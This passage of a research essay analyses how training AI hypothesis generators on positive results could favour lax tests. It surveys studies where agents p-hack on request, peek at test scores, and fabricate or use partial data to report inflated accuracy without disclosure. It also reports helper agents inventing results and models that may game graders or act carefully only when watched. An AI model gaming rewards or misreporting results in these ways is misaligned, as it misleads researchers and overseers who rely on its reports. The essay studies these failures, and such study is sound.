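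The tool could have this effect even if it were worse than a careful researcher. With the settings used in the table, the careful peak disappears once *b*₀ rises from 0.01 to a little above 0.10, even though the most careful labs can still reach 0.25. Effort still improves a lab's hypotheses, but not enough to make up for the lost time and the lost false positives. At *b*₀ = 0.05 the peak still exists, but the valley is about 5% deep instead of 12%.

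A tool could also make effort more valuable if it produced many ideas of mixed quality and labs that studied them closely could pick out the best. If *b*₀ rose to 0.11 but *b*₁ rose to 0.5, the careful peak would return near *e* = 7, with a valley about 20% deep. So the effect on rigor depends on whether the tool helps careless labs more than careful ones, which can't be determined from the average improvement in hypotheses alone.

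Current AI systems can predict, with limited accuracy, which experiments will work without running them. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to rank laboratory experiments by their outcomes, such as the yield of a chemical reaction, without seeing the results. On a scale where random rankings average 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1, the best agent scored 0.478 on the public tasks. The researchers left out comparisons that follow a simple trend and picked many tasks partly for their difficulty, so agents might do better on ordinary questions. Ranking experiments well also doesn't show that an agent can propose hypotheses that turn out to be true.

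When Tu and colleagues raised GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum, the model typically took 4.8 times as long but did not score noticeably higher. If that held for research tools generally, a lab that ran its tool for longer would gain little over one that took the first answer. The tool would raise *b*₀, while *b*₁ would still depend on the researchers' own skill.

Researchers seem to want hypotheses that are likely to be true. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from questions in their own papers. The scientists' willingness to pursue an idea depended more on how probable they thought it was than on its novelty or feasibility. Bao and colleagues also trained a model on the ratings. In biology, it picked the hypothesis that a scientist considered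 more probable in 67% of pairs, against 50% for guessing. Such a model could filter ideas for any lab at almost no cost, but it predicts scientists' opinions, and nobody tested whether the hypotheses it picked were true.

A separate model also suggests that research could become less thorough as ideas become easier to find, even without selection among labs. In *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026), researchers who find promising projects faster become choosier about what they publish but develop each project less fully, because they gain more by spending the time elsewhere.

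Hypotheses that took labs no effort to find would still bring an immediate benefit. If labs at *e* = 7 received hypotheses of which 25% were true and tested them as before, their false discovery rate would fall from 14% to 12% and they would publish more true findings. Rigor would decline only later, as less careful labs became more common, and the model does not estimate how many years that would take. The tool would also separate a lab's choice of hypotheses from its care in testing them, and the outcome in which labs are careful depends on the link between the two.

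## When training an AI idea generator works like selection among labs

Training an idea generator on outcomes can work much like selection among labs. Variation comes from the different ideas the generator writes when a developer gives it the same request many times. The reward takes the place of publications. Inheritance occurs because each round of training adjusts the model's weights, and the adjusted model writes the next ideas.

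The replicator equation, from evolutionary game theory, describes how the shares of competing types change under selection:

d*p*<sub>i</sub>/d*t* = *p*<sub>i</sub>(*R*<sub>i</sub> − *R̄*)

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of ideas of type *i*, *R*<sub>i</sub> is their average reward, and *R̄* is the average reward for all ideas. A type's share grows if its average reward is above *R̄* and shrinks if it is below.

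Suppose each idea comes with a plan for testing it, and the reward is 1 for a positive result and 0 for a null result. Careful plans give a positive result 12.5% of the time and careless plans 68%, the same rates as for the labs with *e* = 75 and *e* = 1 in the 2016 model. If careless ideas start at 1%, then under the equation they reach 50% after 8.3 units of time and 99% after 16.6. The average reward rises from 0.13 to 0.68. But 10% of the hypotheses are true throughout, so the generator has become no better at finding true ones.

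### Which training methods follow the equation

Some learning rules approach the replicator equation as their steps shrink. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, proved this for a simple rule called Cross learning. When a learner tries option *i* and gets a reward *u* between 0 and 1, it raises that option's probability, *p*<sub>i</sub>, by *su*(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>), where *s* is the step size, and lowers every other probability *p*<sub>j</sub> by *sup*<sub>j</sub>. Averaged over the options the learner might try, the change in *p*<sub>i</sub> is *sp*<sub>i</sub>(*R*<sub>i</sub> − *R̄*), which is the replicator equation times the step size. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states their theorem that the learner's random path converges to the equation's solution over any fixed, finite period as the steps shrink. Börgers and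 Sarin also found that, outside certain conditions, there is a second effect, which they call probability matching.

Three other methods lead to the same equation. One is Hedge, which multiplies each option's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* that Hedge is identical to a version of the replicator equation with discrete time steps. Their algorithm, NeuRD, reduces to Hedge if it keeps a separate score for each option and receives every option's reward. Another method is natural gradient ascent, which measures the size of a step by the change in the probabilities rather than in the parameters. The third maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current probabilities.

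Developers of language models mostly use policy gradient methods, which only resemble the replicator equation. In the simplest case, the model has a score for each option and turns the scores into probabilities with softmax, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the option's score. Ordinary gradient ascent raises the score of option *i* at the rate *p*<sub>i</sub>(*R*<sub>i</sub> − *R̄*), whereas the replicator equation would raise it at *R*<sub>i</sub> − *R̄*. The extra factor *p*<sub>i</sub> makes rare options grow much more slowly. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, call the result a "warped" version of the replicator equation.

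Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used policy gradient method, samples a group of answers to the same request, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) showed that GRPO also has the extra probability factor, and that it follows the replicator form if each step includes a penalty for moving away from the current probabilities.

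The table applies these equations to the careless ideas in the example. The step size is the same in every row.

| Training method | Relation to the replicator equation | Time for careless ideas to grow from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Cross learning, Hedge or natural gradient, in small steps | Follows it | 8 |
| Ordinary softmax policy gradient | Resembles it, with an extra probability factor | 97 |
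| GRPO | Resembles it, with the extra factor and scaled rewards | 35 |

All of these methods favor careless ideas, but at very different speeds. To follow the replicator equation, an algorithm that learns from samples must make very large updates whenever a rare option appears. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, found that this makes NeuRD's updates noisier than those of the ordinary policy gradient.

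Barzdukas and colleagues proved that the options with the highest reward eventually replace all the others under both the ordinary policy gradient and the replicator equation. When several options share the highest reward, the replicator equation preserves the ratio between them, while the ordinary policy gradient increases the lead of whichever was more common at the start. So if ideas that are usually true and ideas with lax tests came out positive equally often, training with the ordinary policy gradient would favor whichever kind the starting model produced more often.

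Luck matters too, because the algorithm learns only from the ideas it samples. Rad and colleagues compare the resulting noise to genetic drift. When careless ideas make up 1% of the total, a group of eight contains at least one only 8% of the time, so a rare habit can go unrewarded for a while. In these models, an option that starts with zero probability never appears. Some developers add a bonus for variety. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* matches this bonus to a version of the replicator equation with mutation.

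The equations treat each type of idea as a separate option, but a language model uses the same weights for everything it writes. Barzdukas and colleagues tested whether training can still select among whole patterns of behavior. They taught a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labeled A correctly and refused questions labeled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. Before reinforcement learning, the model chose each name about half the time.

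The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labeled A. The model came to answer as Alice nearly every time, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%. Its accuracy on questions labeled B fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were the same apart from the label. The reward did not depend on the names or on the questions labeled B, so Alice's refusals spread only because they came with her correct answers. The same happened in a model with 27 billion parameters. The researchers had built the two characters into the model, and habits in an ordinary model may be less closely linked. But if an idea generator tends to combine a popular topic with lax tests, rewarding one could spread the other.

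### Who controls the test

A generator that earns 1 for a positive result and 0 for a null result has an average reward of

Pr(+) = *α* + *b*(*W* − *α*)

This is the share of positive results, *bW* + (1 − *b*)*α*, in a different form. If an independent party fixes the test, so that the generator can't change *W* or *α*, the generator can increase its reward only by raising *b*. The reward then favors true hypotheses as long as the test gives positive results more often for true hypotheses than for false ones (*W* > *α*).

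Rad and colleagues found the same condition for models that write computer programs. They trained a model with three billion parameters on Python problems and corrupted the reward so that some wrong programs passed and some correct ones failed. Accuracy on new problems rose when correct programs passed more often than wrong ones, and fell when they passed less often. In their analysis, errors in a fixed test slow learning but don't change its direction as long as *W* − *α* is positive. A test with *α* = 0.67 and *W* = 0.8 has a *W* − *α* of only 0.13, compared with 0.75 for a test with *α* = 0.05 and the same *W*. It would still favor true hypotheses, but only about one-sixth as strongly.

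The direction can change if the generator also affects *α*, for example by choosing what to measure, which outcome counts as success or how to analyze the data. For small changes, the reward rises by *W* − *α* per unit increase in *b* and by 1 − *b* per unit increase in *α*. With *b* = 0.1, *W* = 0.8 and *α* = 0.05, these rates are 0.75 and 0.90, so loosening the test raises the reward more than an equal increase in *b* from finding better hypotheses.

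| Base rate *b* | False positive rate *α* | Average reward | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 36% |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.200 | 20% |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.215 | 63% |
| 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.680 | 1% |
| 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.680 | 88% |

With these values of *W* and *α*, raising *b* increases the reward more per unit than raising *α* once the base rate *b* exceeds 0.25. But raising either one reduces the gain from raising the other. At *α* = 0.67, better hypotheses add only 0.13 per unit of *b*, because the test gives positive results almost as often for false hypotheses as for true ones. At *b* = 0.84, loosening the test adds only 0.16 per unit of *α*. So a generator that first learns either to loosen its tests or to find true hypotheses has little to gain from learning the other.

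The result in practice also depends on which strategy is easier to learn. Finding hypotheses that are true 84% of the time would require a great deal of knowledge about the world and may be impossible in many fields. Choosing an outcome that nearly always gives a positive result could be much easier.

Even a fixed test may be more reliable for some ideas than for others. Suppose one type of idea is true 30% of the time and has a false positive rate of 0.05, while another is true 5% of the time and has a false positive rate of 0.30 because its data are messy. With *W* = 0.8 for both, the average reward is 0.275 for the first type and 0.325 for the second. Training would therefore favor the second type, which is one-sixth as likely to be true, even though the generator never changed the test.

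Something similar happened while researchers were developing the experiments in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. In one task, the generator proposed ways to train a small language model to predict the next piece of text, and several times a proposed change let the model see the text it was supposed to predict. The researchers then froze the evaluation settings and made the model predict one piece at a time. For another task, they put the evaluation code in a separate file that the software carrying out the ideas could not open or change.

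A generator that only proposes ideas has the least control over the test. It usually has some, though, because a research proposal often includes a plan for testing the idea. If the people who run the test follow that plan, the generator can influence *α* through the datasets and measures it suggests. It could also propose vague hypotheses that many results would seem to support.

A system that runs its own tests also controls the analysis. It can try several analyses and keep one that gives a positive result, or stop collecting data once the result looks positive. A system that writes the whole paper can also decide which results to report. These practices raise *u*, the bias term in Ioannidis's formula, which is the share of would-be null results that become positive. Each unit of *u* adds 1 − Pr(+) to the reward, or 0.875 at the starting values in the table, which is nearly as much as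 a unit of *α* adds. AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory carry a project from idea to experiment, but the work on them did not study how to train a generator on the results.

### The reward signals now in use

Developers use measured results and other signals to train idea generators or to choose among the generators' ideas. Many of the other signals come from people's judgments of ideas or papers, and developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgments.

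Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAREWARD*, trained such a model on 19,670 pairs of research ideas, one supposedly better than the other. The pairs came from conference papers and their peer reviews, papers with very different citation counts, and automated comparisons of ideas. On new pairs of one accepted and one rejected submission from recent AI conferences, the better version of IdeaReward picked the accepted one 68% of the time, compared with 63% for the best of 23 other evaluators. Xin and colleagues used it to choose the best of several generated ideas, and they suggest that reward models could also guide training. Their format for an idea includes an experimental plan with datasets and measures, so it covers choices that can affect *α*.

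Another system, TIGER, trains an idea generator to match a single researcher's taste. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked two PhD researchers and three language models to rate 2,000 ideas each, then trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores. They used the predicted ratings to train idea generators with GRPO. One PhD researcher preferred an idea from the generator trained on their predicted ratings to one from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the other did so in 17 of 30. With so few comparisons, either result could be due to chance.

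TIGER subtracts points for several faults, including repeating earlier work, proposing studies that are hard to carry out, and presenting expected outcomes as established results. A second model rewrites each idea in neutral language before the reward model scores it, so persuasive wording should not raise the score. These measures could discourage some unsupported claims, but the training process includes no test of whether the ideas are true.

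Citations are a third source of rewards. In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a generator on a reward model's predictions of how often other papers would cite an idea. Gu and colleagues mention two other generators, one trained on preferences learned from citations and one on checklist-based feedback.

| System | Basis of the score | Use of the score | Does anyone test the generated ideas during training? |
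|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* | Measured performance | Training and search | Yes, with a fixed evaluation |
| Xin and colleagues | Predictions learned from reviews, citations and automated comparisons | Choosing among ideas | No |
| Gu and colleagues | Predicted rating by one researcher, minus penalties | Training | No |
| Kale and colleagues | Predicted citations | Training | No |

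Only the system in the first row is rewarded for a measured outcome. The reward models based on reviews and citations predict outcomes and could learn the biases in those outcomes. If reviewers prefer positive results, accepted papers will more often contain ideas that tend to produce them, either because the ideas are true or because researchers test them loosely. A reward model trained on acceptance could then learn to favor both kinds of idea. Xin and colleagues found that people's choice of the best idea matched the papers' outcomes in 84.5% of 200 comparisons. This is some evidence that acceptance and citations reflect how good an idea looks to people, but not that the favored ideas are more often true.

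TIGER's reward is a judgment of an idea's promise, so the formula for Pr(+) doesn't apply directly. But researchers learn their taste partly from seeing which projects succeed. If lax methods helped those projects succeed, a generator trained on a researcher's taste could learn to favor similar projects, much as a student might.

### Averages and winners

Penalties for false findings did little in the 2016 model because the labs that others copied were mostly those lucky enough not to be caught. Training on average reward doesn't have this problem. If a false positive earns 1 point, and checkers catch it with probability *q* and take away *c* points, it earns 1 − *qc* on average. Once *c* exceeds 1/*q*, a false positive earns less than a null result, so training discourages it. If checkers catch only 2% of false positives, any penalty above 50 points is enough.

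The outcome is different if developers carry out many runs and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose each run produces 20 false positives, with *q* = 0.02 and *c* = 100. The average score is −20, but 67% of runs have no false positive caught, and these score 20. A careful run with eight true findings and no false ones would score 8. With ten careless runs, the top score is almost certain to be 20, however large the penalty. Checkers would have to catch about 13% of false positives to have a better than even chance of penalizing all ten runs, and about 22% if there were 100 runs.

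Some methods for generating ideas are designed to select successful ones. The evolutionary search in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* takes earlier ideas that beat the baseline and asks the model for new variants that combine their strengths. A penalty large enough to push an idea below the baseline removes it from this group, so increasing the penalty further has no effect.

GRPO is not very sensitive to the size of a penalty, because it divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has four careless ideas that always produce false positives and four careful ideas that produce null results. With *q* = 0.02, checkers catch none of the false positives in 92% of such groups, and the careless ideas get scaled rewards of +1 while the careful ones get −1. If the checkers catch one of the false positives, that idea's raw reward is −99, but the penalty also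 makes the standard deviation much larger, so its scaled reward is only about −2.6. The other seven ideas all get about +0.4.

Over many groups like this, the careless ideas have an average scaled reward of about +0.9, although their average raw reward is −1, so GRPO would make them more common. In this example, no penalty, however large, would reverse that unless checkers caught about a quarter of the false positives. A method that subtracted the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation would follow the raw average and make the careless ideas less common. So even when developers don't pick winners, whether a rare but heavy penalty works can depend on whether the training algorithm divides by the standard deviation.

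### Where the comparison with labs fails

A field contains many labs, each with its own methods, but an idea generator is usually a single learner. When training makes a type of idea less common, nothing equivalent to a lab closing happens, and the generator can still produce that type occasionally. What the generator learns from one idea can also affect related ideas it has never tried, whereas a lab in the 2016 model passes its methods only to its direct descendants. Training could therefore spread a careless habit more quickly and across more subjects than copying among labs would. Evolution strategies are closer to a population of labs. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) describes them as a population-based search over a model's parameters, though the usual version combines the results into one model at each step.

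Careless labs in the 2016 model also benefited from finishing more studies in the same time. An idea generator is usually rewarded for each idea, so a quick study has no advantage unless a slow one fails to finish. In the example, careless ideas therefore receive 5.4 times the reward of careful ones, a smaller gap than the 8.7-fold difference in output between careless and careful labs.

Developers can also tie a generator to its starting model by subtracting a penalty from the reward as the probabilities move away from their original values. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and a coefficient, *β*, sets the strength of the tie. With separate options, the best probabilities under such a penalty are proportional to

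*p*<sub>i</sub>(0) · exp(*R*<sub>i</sub>/*β*)

where *p*<sub>i</sub>(0) is the starting probability. With *β* = 1, careless ideas in the example would rise only from 1% to 1.7%. With *β* = 0.1 they would reach 72%, and with *β* = 0.01 nearly 100%. A tie can therefore stop selection well short of the extreme, but a strong one also limits how much the generator can learn about which ideas are true.

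In practice, the KL penalty is often weak. Kale and colleagues used *β* = 0.01, though their rewards are on a different scale from those in the example. Barzdukas and colleagues used *β* = 0.04 in a version of the two-character experiment that distinguished the characters by language instead of name, and training still selected one at the expense of the other. The researchers who compared evolution strategies with GRPO turned the penalty off to make the comparison cleaner.

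A developer has more control over a generator's rewards than anyone has over the rewards in science, where no one is in charge of a field's incentives and changing them can take decades. The developer can read the ideas, notice a suspicious pattern, change the reward and start again from an earlier version of the model. The researchers who froze their evaluation after finding leaks did much the same. But developers must first notice the problem, and a rising average reward looks the same whether it comes from better hypotheses or looser tests. A mistake is easier to recognize when a model suddenly predicts text far too well than when a false finding in biology is plausible.

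The comparison could also fail because a capable system may understand how its reward works. Barzdukas and colleagues cite work by Schoen and Nitishinskaya reporting that models sometimes reason about whether they are in training or under evaluation, and about what the likely grading system would score highest. An idea generator that deliberately chose a weak test because it expected a higher score would be closer to a researcher who games a metric than to a lab that inherited bad habits. It might also find a weakness in the grading that trial and error would have missed, or behave carefully only when it expected someone to check.

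### Selection among competing tools

Selection could also act among AI tools, even if no developer trains a generator on outcomes. Scientists can switch to tools that seem to work, and companies can copy the features of successful products or base new versions on them. If scientists judge a tool by how many positive results they get with it, tools with looser tests will tend to win customers.

Suppose two tools propose and test hypotheses with the same base rate of 0.1 and the same detection rate of 0.8, but one has a false positive rate of 0.05 and the other 0.15. Over 40 projects, the first would give a scientist about five positive results and the second between eight and nine, with about three true findings in each set. The scientist would see that the second tool produced more results long before anyone knew which ones were false. A developer who made the second tool more careful might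 then lose customers, so controlling the training reward would not be enough to remove the pressure.

We can only guess how strong this pressure is, and it should vary with the customer. A drug company that plans to spend heavily on following up a result has good reason to prefer the more careful tool, because false leads would waste that money. A researcher who needs a publication before the next job application has less reason to prefer it, because they may have changed jobs by the time the finding fails.

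## What experiments show about AI systems that propose and test ideas

The comparison with labs suggests that if a developer trains an idea generator on positive results and the generator can influence the tests, the false discovery rate should rise. An experiment could check this. Training might also teach the generator to pick better hypotheses, which would lower the rate. For example, if the false positive rate *α* doubled from 0.05 to 0.10 while power *W* stayed at 0.8, the base rate of true hypotheses would have to rise from 0.10 to 0.18 to keep the false discovery rate at 36%.

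A proper test needs a reward for positive results, a system with some control over the analysis, and researchers who know which hypotheses are true. No published study seems to have all three, but several have some.

### Training on measured results

Few studies change a generator's weights in response to measured results. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* did so with Qwen3-30B, an open-weight language model, using GRPO on two problems. In the first, the generator proposed changes to code that trains a small language model for 25 minutes, and the reward was 1 divided by the small model's final prediction error. In the second, it proposed changes to code that trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve math problems, and the reward was the share of validation problems that model solved. In each round of the generator's training, software carried out 128 ideas for the first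 problem or 256 for the second.

The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds on the language problem, and from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds on the math problem. The best idea in each round did not improve, apparently because the generator had learned to propose safer ideas. Code that failed received no reward, so proposing ideas that were easy to implement reliably raised the average. Ideas that followed long reasoning failed more often, and the reasoning became much shorter during training.

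The ideas also became more alike. At the start, 51 of the 128 ideas for the language problem were one of two standard changes, and by the end 119 were. One change was to swap the method of normalizing the network's internal signals, and the other was to average the model's weights over the course of training. The researchers tried showing the generator earlier results, rewarding longer reasoning and penalizing similar ideas, but they saw no clear gains in the first rounds and stopped.

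Even after training, the average idea scored lower than the unmodified code, which would have earned about 0.307 on the language problem and 0.480 on the math problem. Much of the rise in reward could therefore have come from fewer failures, with little improvement in the ideas that ran.

Selection favored ideas that were easy to implement, a trait nobody had meant to reward. It didn't favor lax testing, because the researchers had frozen the evaluation. The result therefore resembles labs retreating to safe projects more than labs publishing false findings, and it can't show what the generator would have learned if it had controlled the test.

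The same researchers had more success with evolutionary search, which does not change the model's weights. Using Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the search raised accuracy on the math problem from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% that the best student in a Stanford course had reached on the same task. However, the 69.4% is the highest validation score among 500 ideas, and the researchers did not check it on separate data. Most of the 21-point gain is probably real, but some of it is likely due to luck because it comes from the top score among so many.

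### Searching the same data for an answer

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, measured how many false positives this kind of search produces. They built randomized experiments from real databases, such as one of Amazon reviews, and gave the treatment no effect, so any significant result was a false positive. Eleven language models analyzed the experiments. Each could adjust for what people had done before the experiment, a legitimate way to make an estimate more precise. Each model had ten rounds to revise the adjustment after seeing the estimated effect and its confidence interval. It then chose an analysis and reported to a product team whether the effect was significant.

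The models reported a false effect in 11.1% of experiments. Their first analyses, chosen before they saw any results, would have given 7.5%, and the intended rate was 5%. When the researchers made the models commit to an analysis of each batch of data before seeing its outcomes, the rate was 6.8%, so the search seems to have caused the increase. With *b* = 0.1 and *W* = 0.8, going from 7.5% to 11.1% would raise the false discovery rate from 46% to 56%.

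That is a substantial effect given how limited the models' options were. They could change only the adjustment, which usually moves the estimate little in a randomized experiment, and could not drop participants or switch to another outcome. The product team also asked whether there was an effect and did not ask for help finding one. However, the models' weights never changed, so a lucky choice in one experiment could not make similar choices more common in the next.

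Real users apply more pressure. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps people analyze online experiments. Experimenters wanted positive results, and in some sessions the agent suggested ways to get them, such as removing days with unfavorable readings. Some users asked whether any seven-day period was significant, or asked for a valid reason to exclude a particular date. The paper does not report the share of sessions in which this happened. It also cites Asher and colleagues, who found that coding agents may refuse to p-hack (try analyses until one is significant) but then do it when someone rewords the request.

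A stated belief can be enough to sway an AI agent's analysis, even when no one requests a particular result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents one of two opposing views on a disputed question, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They gave all the agents the same data and told them to analyze it rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and picked one to report. The study covered four questions, with 20 agents on each side.

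The two sides reported systematically different results on all four questions. On immigration, the gap between their average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. The researchers then shuffled the data so that immigration had no real relationship with attitudes to welfare. The agents still disagreed in the expected direction, with a gap about two fifths of its original size.

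According to the logs, both sides got nearly the same results in the first round. The gap grew as agents reacted to what they found, and again when they chose which model to report. One agent with pro-immigration views saw a negative estimate, attributed it to differences between countries and added controls. An agent with the opposite view took a similar estimate as evidence for its position.

Each choice was defensible, which made the bias hard to see in the finished reports. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 analyses, and a majority of human reviewers found none in 31 of the 40 they checked. The human reviewers did not agree very well, so the second figure is rough. An outcome reward could plausibly act like a belief in a positive answer, but these agents got that belief from a paragraph of instructions, not from training.

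In another study of immigration and social policy, the bias entered when the AI agents gave their verdict on the hypothesis. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, ran two coding agents 20 times each and examined their choice of statistical methods separately from their verdicts. According to *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), a guide for users of one of the agents, wording the task as a request for confirmation raised the share of supportive verdicts from 10% to 90%. The agents did this mainly by leaving out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict, which fixing the statistical analysis in advance would not prevent.

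Some false positives occur without pressure to find a result or belief in the hypothesis. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) gives examples of agents that answered "yes" on data with no real signal, sometimes because they misread p-values. One agent compared tooth loss in humans and other primates, found no significant difference in any comparison, and still scored the evidence at 60 out of 100 in favor of the hypothesis. When data has no signal, every mistake is a wrong "yes", so such data can't show whether agents' mistakes mostly favor positive results, as psychologists' mistakes do.

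### Choosing which result to report

A system that runs a whole project also has to decide which of its experiments to develop and write up. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined how Agent Laboratory and version 2 of AI Scientist make this choice. In machine learning, researchers normally use validation data to compare versions of a method and save the test data for one final measurement. If they choose the version with the best test score and report that score, they tend to overstate how well it works. Both systems judge the candidate experiments with a language model that has access to the test scores.

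Luo and colleagues invented a puzzle, classifying sequences of colored shapes by a hidden rule, so that no language model could have been trained on it. They collected 20 research projects from each system, each with five candidate experiments ranked from best to worst on all scores. In the control condition, the system chose among the candidates with their original scores. In the manipulated condition, the researchers reversed the test scores, so the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. Each system chose ten times per project in each condition.

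| System | Condition | Chose the best candidate on training and validation | Chose the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Control | 78.5% | 1% |
| Agent Laboratory | Test scores reversed | 43.5% | 10% |
| AI Scientist v2 | Control | 82% | 0% |
| AI Scientist v2 | Test scores reversed | 31.5% | 49% |

Reversing the test scores made a difference, so the systems were using them. The effect was much larger in AI Scientist v2, which picked the worst candidate about half the time.

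The reversed candidates do well on validation data and badly on test data, which would make a careful researcher suspect a mistake, so some of the shift may reflect reasonable suspicion. The experiment also doesn't measure how many false claims result. To illustrate the danger, if five useless methods each had an independent 5% chance of looking significantly better than the standard one, at least one would do so 23% of the time.

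Luo and colleagues found other faults, only some of which favored positive results. When they gave AI Scientist v2 the best published score on each dataset, 47% of the datasets it chose were easy ones, compared with 18% without those scores. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four datasets on the list, which is careless but not biased. Neither system seemed to choose between two accuracy measures based on which gave the better score.

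In a separate check, the researchers gave AI Scientist v2 data with deliberately wrong labels, which limited honest accuracy to 70% or 80%. In four of 20 runs, the system reported 97% or more after using only part of the data or making up its own. It did not always disclose this in the finished papers. An automated auditor was right about the various faults 51% of the time when it read only the papers, which is no better than guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

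Both systems are old, and newer ones may choose differently. But the fault is partly in their design, because a better language model in the same system would still have access to the test scores.

### What the systems propose

A bias toward positive findings could begin before any test. Bao and colleagues gave 26 language models the research problem and background from scientists' recent papers, but not the scientists' hypotheses, and asked the models to propose hypotheses. They then used a classifier to identify null hypotheses, which predict that an effect is absent. Human authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, and every model proposed them far less often than that. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models did. The gap remained when the models read the paper's introduction, and systems that searched the web also rarely proposed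 null hypotheses.

One possible cause is preference training, which adjusts a model toward answers that people like and can make it too agreeable. But base models, which have not had this training, did not consistently propose more null hypotheses. This suggests that preference training is not the only cause. Bao and colleagues also suspect publication bias, since models learn from a literature in which null findings are scarce.

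Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, put more weight on preference training. They argue that it narrows the range of hypotheses, and report that 12 leading models from four providers converged on similar ones. But the models also learned from much of the same text, so similarity among finished models can't show which stage of training caused it. Bao and colleagues also found convergence, but only among models that answer without reasoning first. The hypotheses of reasoning models were about as varied as those of human authors.

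The shortage of null hypotheses is weak evidence about false discoveries. If a system proposes that a drug has no effect and the data support this, the result is positive, even though the hypothesis is null. Human authors also propose null hypotheses so rarely that losing all of them would hardly change the base rate. The finding matters more as a sign that a generator can pick up a slant from its training text before anyone rewards it for outcomes.

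Bao and colleagues looked for similar patterns in 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025. The share of papers without any null statement rose after the release of ChatGPT, but much else changed in those years, so the trend alone doesn't show that AI caused the rise. They also present a stylized model of how science might change if researchers used AI uncritically, but it doesn't estimate how likely those changes are.

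Their survey bears more directly on training, because developers sometimes use language models to score ideas. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable answers, producing 25,139 sets of ratings of AI-generated hypotheses. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, while AI judges placed nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. The correlation between the judges' ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35. The judges also considered AI-generated hypotheses more novel than the authors' own. On a nine-point scale, one judge gave the AI-generated hypotheses an average of 6.67 and the authors' 4.36. A generator trained on such a judge's ratings would get little indication that an idea was bad.

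*Dead Science Walking* (2026), a position paper on publication bias in AI research systems, proposes testing whether AI judges also prefer positive findings to null ones by showing them positive and null accounts with equal factual support. It leaves the experiment to future work.

### Agents that reported negative results

Two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provide the strongest evidence against a general drift toward positive results. In each, the researchers gave an AI agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to grade its work. One question was about personas in language models, and the other was about how to detect changes in a table of data that could mislead a model. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model access for each project.

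Both agents began with marketable claims but dropped them and reported negative results when their experiments didn't support those claims. The researchers read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a better story. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand, 7 had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking. In a repeat of the second project, GPT-5.6 Sol registered its hypotheses and also reached a negative finding. Helper agents misreported or invented results five times, but the main agent, which had been instructed to double-check them, caught every case.

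The agents' restraint is more impressive because they knew that reviewers would grade them by the standards of a leading conference, where a striking claim might have helped.

But the negative results were weak. The agents tested their first ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them quickly. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and argued that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap". In the lab models' terms, these agents had a low detection rate, so they may have discarded true ideas.

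The agents also had to hand in a paper, and they could finish it by reporting a negative result. Some of the collaborators thought settling on a negative result so early was similar to gaming the task. The researchers disagreed because the agents had not deceived anyone to get a high score.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, saw nearly the opposite in four attempts at autonomous research with older models. The models repeatedly declared success despite obvious failures, and drafts presented ordinary work as the first of its kind. Trehan and Chopra suspect that preference training had made the models too agreeable, but did not test this. Even so, the one successful project produced a paper about a method that failed, and a conference for AI-written research accepted the paper.

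Together, the two studies cover six projects, plus a few repeats, and differ in models, instructions and topics. They suggest that agents can report failure honestly but can also hide it behind enthusiastic language. Neither study trained an agent on its results, so a habit that worked in one project could not spread to the next.

### How to test the prediction directly

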